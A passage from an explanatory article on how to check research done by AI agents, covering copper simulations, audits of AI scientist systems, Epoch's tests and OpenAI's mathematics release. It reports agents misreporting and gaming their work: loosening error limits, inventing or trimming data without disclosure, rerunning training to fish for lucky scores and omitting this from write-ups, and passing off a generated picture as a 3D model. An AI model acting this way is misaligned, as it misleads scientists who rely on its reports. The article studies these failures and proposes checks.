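An agent can finish a task within its permissions and without an error message, and still return a wrong result. The method or its settings may not suit the question, as when the debugging agent loosened a simulation's error limit. The input data may be wrong. The agent may report only its best runs, or write a summary that doesn't match its output files.

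Wrong input can come from the scientist too. In the prompt for the phylogenetic run, nine of the ten genes code for flagellin, the protein that forms the long filament bacteria swim with, but the gene given for *Listeria* is fliM, which codes for part of the switch that reverses the motor. A tree makes sense only for proteins that share an ancestor, and these two have none that is known. An alignment program will line them up anyway and finish normally. If *Listeria* was among the six species that the agent analysed, its place in the tree means nothing. Pan and colleagues had the agent build trees with three different programs to validate the result, but all three started from the same alignment, so the trees could match and still be wrong about *Listeria*.

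### 49 structures or 50

In the copper case study, Pan and colleagues report in the text that the first structure, which has 32 atoms, has a final energy of −130.71 eV and that the later batch contains 49 structures. The agent's summary, shown in a screenshot in the appendix, gives −131.229 eV and 50 structures.

The energies differ by 0.519 eV, or

0.519 / 32 ≈ 0.016 eV per atom

The two figures differ by more than a well-converged calculation should vary between repeats with the same model and starting structure. They therefore probably come from different runs, perhaps with different versions of MACE, the machine-learning model the agent chose. The summary doesn't identify the version the agent used for the single structure.

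The crystal's dimensions look right. The summary gives a cube 7.281 ångströms wide, which is two copper unit cells, so each cell is 3.64 Å across, within 1% of the measured value. But this doesn't confirm that the energy is correct, because two versions of a model can give nearly the same atomic spacing but different energies.

A few records would settle both questions:

- the number of structures in the batch's input file and in its output file;
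- the exact model version, numerical precision and stopping rule for each run;
- the job ID and output file behind each number in the text.

If the input file contained 50 structures and the output file 49, the agent lost one and somebody should find out why. If both contained 50, the text is wrong or describes another run. The mismatch doesn't affect the paper's main claim that agents can operate these services, but a materials scientist who wanted to reuse the energy wouldn't know which value to use.

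The file-system case study has a similar problem. The prompt asked for up to 10,000 events and told the agent not to downsample. The agent's chart, titled "Today's Lustre Activity Summary" (Lustre is the file system), covers only 87 events, which the caption describes as sampled. Even if the agent had picked them at random, a type of event that made up 20% of the sample could be from about 12% to 28% of the day's activity. The agent still wrote three paragraphs on the patterns it had found.

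### Agreement with published values

Only the quantum chemistry case, which covers six battery solvents, compares a result with outside evidence. Pan and colleagues describe the calculated energy gaps as consistent with published literature, and take this to confirm that the agent calculated them correctly.

The paper gives little evidence for this. It cites one article, by Shakourian-Fard and colleagues (2016), and its text doesn't list the old and new values side by side or say how close they had to be to count as consistent. "Consistent" could mean that each new value was within 1% of the old one, or only that the six solvents came out in roughly the same order.

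The prompt also fixed the method of calculation and supplied the starting structures. Close agreement would therefore show that the agent can write working code for a prescribed calculation, but not that it can choose a suitable method. That choice matters because different standard approximations can change a calculated gap by an electronvolt or more.

Published values have another drawback as a test. The model may have seen them in training and could in principle report one without calculating it, so the job's output has to show that the number came from the calculation. A stronger test would include a molecule with no published value, have a chemist calculate the value separately, and set the permitted difference between the two results in advance.

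### Audits of AI scientists

AI scientist systems are agents that carry out a whole research project, from idea to written paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for faults that readers of the systems' papers would easily miss.

The research problem was invented so that neither system could have seen it before. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", determines whether the string is accepted. Each system has to develop a method that predicts whether a string will be accepted.

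The first experiment offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty, under random names and in random order, and asked the system to choose four. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. Someone picking at random would do so once in 4,845 tries. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest fifth, compared with 18.0% when the scores were missing. This mistake is more worrying because a method tested mostly on easy data will look better than it is.

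Luo and colleagues then checked whether the systems used the test answers. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers, so that even a method that had learned the rule perfectly could score only 80% or 70%, and a higher score would reveal a fault. Neither system had used the test answers, but one of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored 71% when the maximum should have been 70%. The code from that run showed that the system had used only part of the data. In another run, it made up a dataset, according to its logs to save time. Neither resulting paper disclosed this. The AI Scientist v2 also reduced or invented data in five runs, and its papers didn't always mention it.

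In the last experiment, Luo and colleagues tested for selective reporting. They swapped the test scores of five finished projects so that the project with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, then had each system pick the project most worth publishing. Both systems favoured high test scores even when the other results were weak. This is a fault because test data should only measure the final method, and a system that uses it to choose among many methods will tend to choose a lucky one. If equally good runs have normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 will on average be 1.54σ above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5σ above it.

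Both systems ran on models that are now old, so these rates don't describe current agents, but selective reporting has not disappeared. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

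Once Epoch had discounted the lucky runs, Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Sol's method gave 15% of the improvement in the human paper, after an adjustment for its slower training. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did better, but its training data probably included the paper, and it based its method on the paper's without saying so. The test covered one research problem and a handful of agents, so it shows that current agents can report selectively but not how often they do.

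### Epoch's own work as a test

Epoch also tests models on work its staff do regularly. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

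One of Astra's mistakes clearly shows how working code can lead to a wrong conclusion. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Someone who read only its conclusions might well have believed this.

Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes a November round with six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

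One missed requirement can spoil a whole analysis, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that 82% of the work was usable. The tasks also come from a single organisation that mainly studies AI. They are still closer to what a scientist asks of an agent than most benchmark tasks are, because the grader judges the finished work as well as whether the agent completed the task.

### From proofs to new experiments

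The easier it is to check a result without the agent that produced it, the less anyone has to trust that agent. Mathematics is the easiest case, because programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the proof passes, it does not matter who or what wrote it. A person still has to read the formal statement to confirm that it expresses the theorem they wanted.

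On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the release and reflect only the errors found in one day. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

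The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. People have to check the other 400 or so, at least until someone translates them into a formal language.

*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI therefore published a small selection of the attempts. This does no harm in mathematics, because a valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed. But if an agent ran 4,000 experiments on noisy data and published the best 372, most of those results might be flukes.

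Simulations come next, because many can be compared with a known answer. The comparison can expose mistakes in the agent's result or in the work it is checked against. In Liu and colleagues' weather case, the agent also found a wrong unit in the original paper's text.

In the landslide case, the output had to be identical, so the agent couldn't dismiss a small difference as rounding. This requirement exposed two bugs, which Liu and colleagues confirmed with separate analysis tools and reported to the program's developers. They propose building such checks into the workflow. A scheduler normally counts a job as completed when the program exits without an error. In their scheme, the job would first enter a "validating" state and would count as completed only after passing a scientific test chosen for that task.

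Such a test covers only the conditions it includes. A program that reproduces one known landslide may be wrong about a steeper slope. Comparing a program with an older one does not reveal mistakes that the two programs share.

Analyses of noisy data are harder to check because there is often no known answer, and several analyses may be reasonable. A scientist has to decide, for example, which outliers to drop and which variables to include. An agent that tries 20 independent analyses of data with no real effect has a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test for significance. The best protection is to keep some data where the agent can't reach it, and to test the final analysis on that data once. The scientist can easily set this data aside before starting the agent, but not after the agent has seen everything.

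New experiments are the hardest to check. Repeating the greenhouse study at Oak Ridge would take another 40 days and 360 more plants, and X-rays may have altered or used up a beamline sample. Much of the checking therefore has to happen while the experiment runs. At the National Synchrotron Light Source II, the scientist saw from a plot that the agent was measuring on too coarse a grid. If nobody had noticed until after the session, the group would have needed more beam time. The strongest evidence is a repeat by another laboratory, but few results are repeated this way.

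The order isn't strict. Some simulations have no benchmark, and some experiments take an hour to repeat.

### What each check misses

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the recorded steps | Invented numbers, unrecorded changes, results that depend on a lucky run | A wrong method or wrong input, which gives the same wrong answer again |
| An independent method | A fault in one program or algorithm | Mistakes in data or assumptions that both methods share |
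| Hidden control cases | Faults that affect cases with known answers | Faults that affect only the real cases |
| A second model as reviewer | Contradictions between a paper, its code and its logs | Mistakes that both models tend to make |
| Expert review | Unsuitable methods and implausible results | Runs, data and code that the expert never sees |

A rerun is the natural first step because it can be mostly automated, though it needs a good provenance record. It would probably have explained the two copper energies. But it wouldn't have helped with the table in which four copies of a program each wrote out every sample, because it would have produced the same duplicates.

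A scientist can test an agent with hidden controls, such as samples whose answers are known or a copy of the data with the labels shuffled so that no real pattern remains. If the agent finds a pattern in the shuffled data, it has made a mistake. The reversed answers in the audit by Luo and colleagues worked in much the same way. If a fault corrupts one case in ten at random, 20 controls will reveal it about 88% of the time. The agent must not be able to tell which cases are controls. Controls also can't show whether the scientist asked a sensible question.

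A second model can review an agent's work at little cost. Luo and colleagues tested this approach by having a model judge whether a paper from an AI scientist system contained one of the faults. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, little better than a coin toss, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Let b be the share of papers that are sound and a the reviewer's accuracy, which for simplicity is the same for sound and faulty papers. The share of approved papers that are sound is then

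ba / (ba + (1 − b)(1 − a))

If 80% of the papers are sound, then 81% of those approved by a reviewer who reads only the paper will be sound, compared with 92% of those approved by a reviewer who also has the logs and code. The second reviewer would still wrongly reject about a quarter of the sound papers, so a person would have to recheck the rejected ones.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares a model's reviews of papers with reviews that also cover the files behind them. It concludes that the model's verdict can't be trusted on its own, and that the fuller review reveals three kinds of failure.

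An example from freelance design shows why reviewers need to open the files an agent submits. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project in which GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom. It submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A reviewer who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work. The Center built an automatic judge that opens the files in real applications, but it still considers human judges necessary.

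Adding more reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of the errors, both miss the same 4% when their misses are independent, and 12% when the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Some correlation between models is likely, since 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested made mistakes on the same version of one question. A model is an especially poor judge of its own work. In Epoch's November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

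Experts are better able to notice when a method doesn't suit the question. A microbiologist would probably have questioned the *Listeria* gene. But experts usually read the paper and not the code. Papers by AI scientist systems, with varying amounts of human help, have passed review at workshops of one major AI conference and in the main track of another. This shows that reviewers found the papers acceptable, but it is little evidence that anyone had checked the results.

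### Do agents need stricter standards than people?

A scientist could reasonably argue that the same standards should apply to people and agents, because a result is only as good as its evidence. People also choose flattering analyses and mix up files. The two copper energies may well be a human copying error. An agent's work can be easier to check than a person's, since software can log every step and few people keep such complete notes. A separate rule for agents would also be hard to apply when most projects mix human and agent work, and it might tempt scientists to hide how much an agent did.

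One reason to hold agents to a higher standard is the volume of work they produce. If a mathematician needed a week (an invented figure) to check one of OpenAI's manuscripts by hand, checking the roughly 400 without proof code would take nearly eight years. Luo and colleagues also point out that an AI system can try many more analyses than a person before it picks one to report. And if several laboratories confirm a result with the same model, they may all be repeating one mistake.

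Agents also write well about poor results. In Epoch's experiment, the write-ups described the new methods in detail but left out that those methods were unhelpful, already known or both, though according to Owen and Bye they weren't directly untrue. Reviewers can sometimes tell from a vague or clumsy methods section that a person's work is weak, but an agent's report may not show such signs.

These are good reasons to require more records from agents, but not to change what counts as adequate evidence. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for any research an AI system conducts by itself. The improvement from 51% to 74% is the best evidence for this recommendation, although it comes from one model reviewing the work of two old systems. The logs should include every attempt, so a reader can tell whether a result came from the first attempt or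 was the best of fifty. Human researchers could provide the same records but would have to keep many of them by hand, while an agent's harness can save them automatically.

How much checking a result needs depends on how it will be used. If a scientist uses an agent's plot only to decide which simulation to run next, a mistake will probably waste one run. If other people will build on the result, someone should check it by a method that doesn't depend on the agent, ideally before the next paper uses it. Two of OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts failed because of an error in the third.
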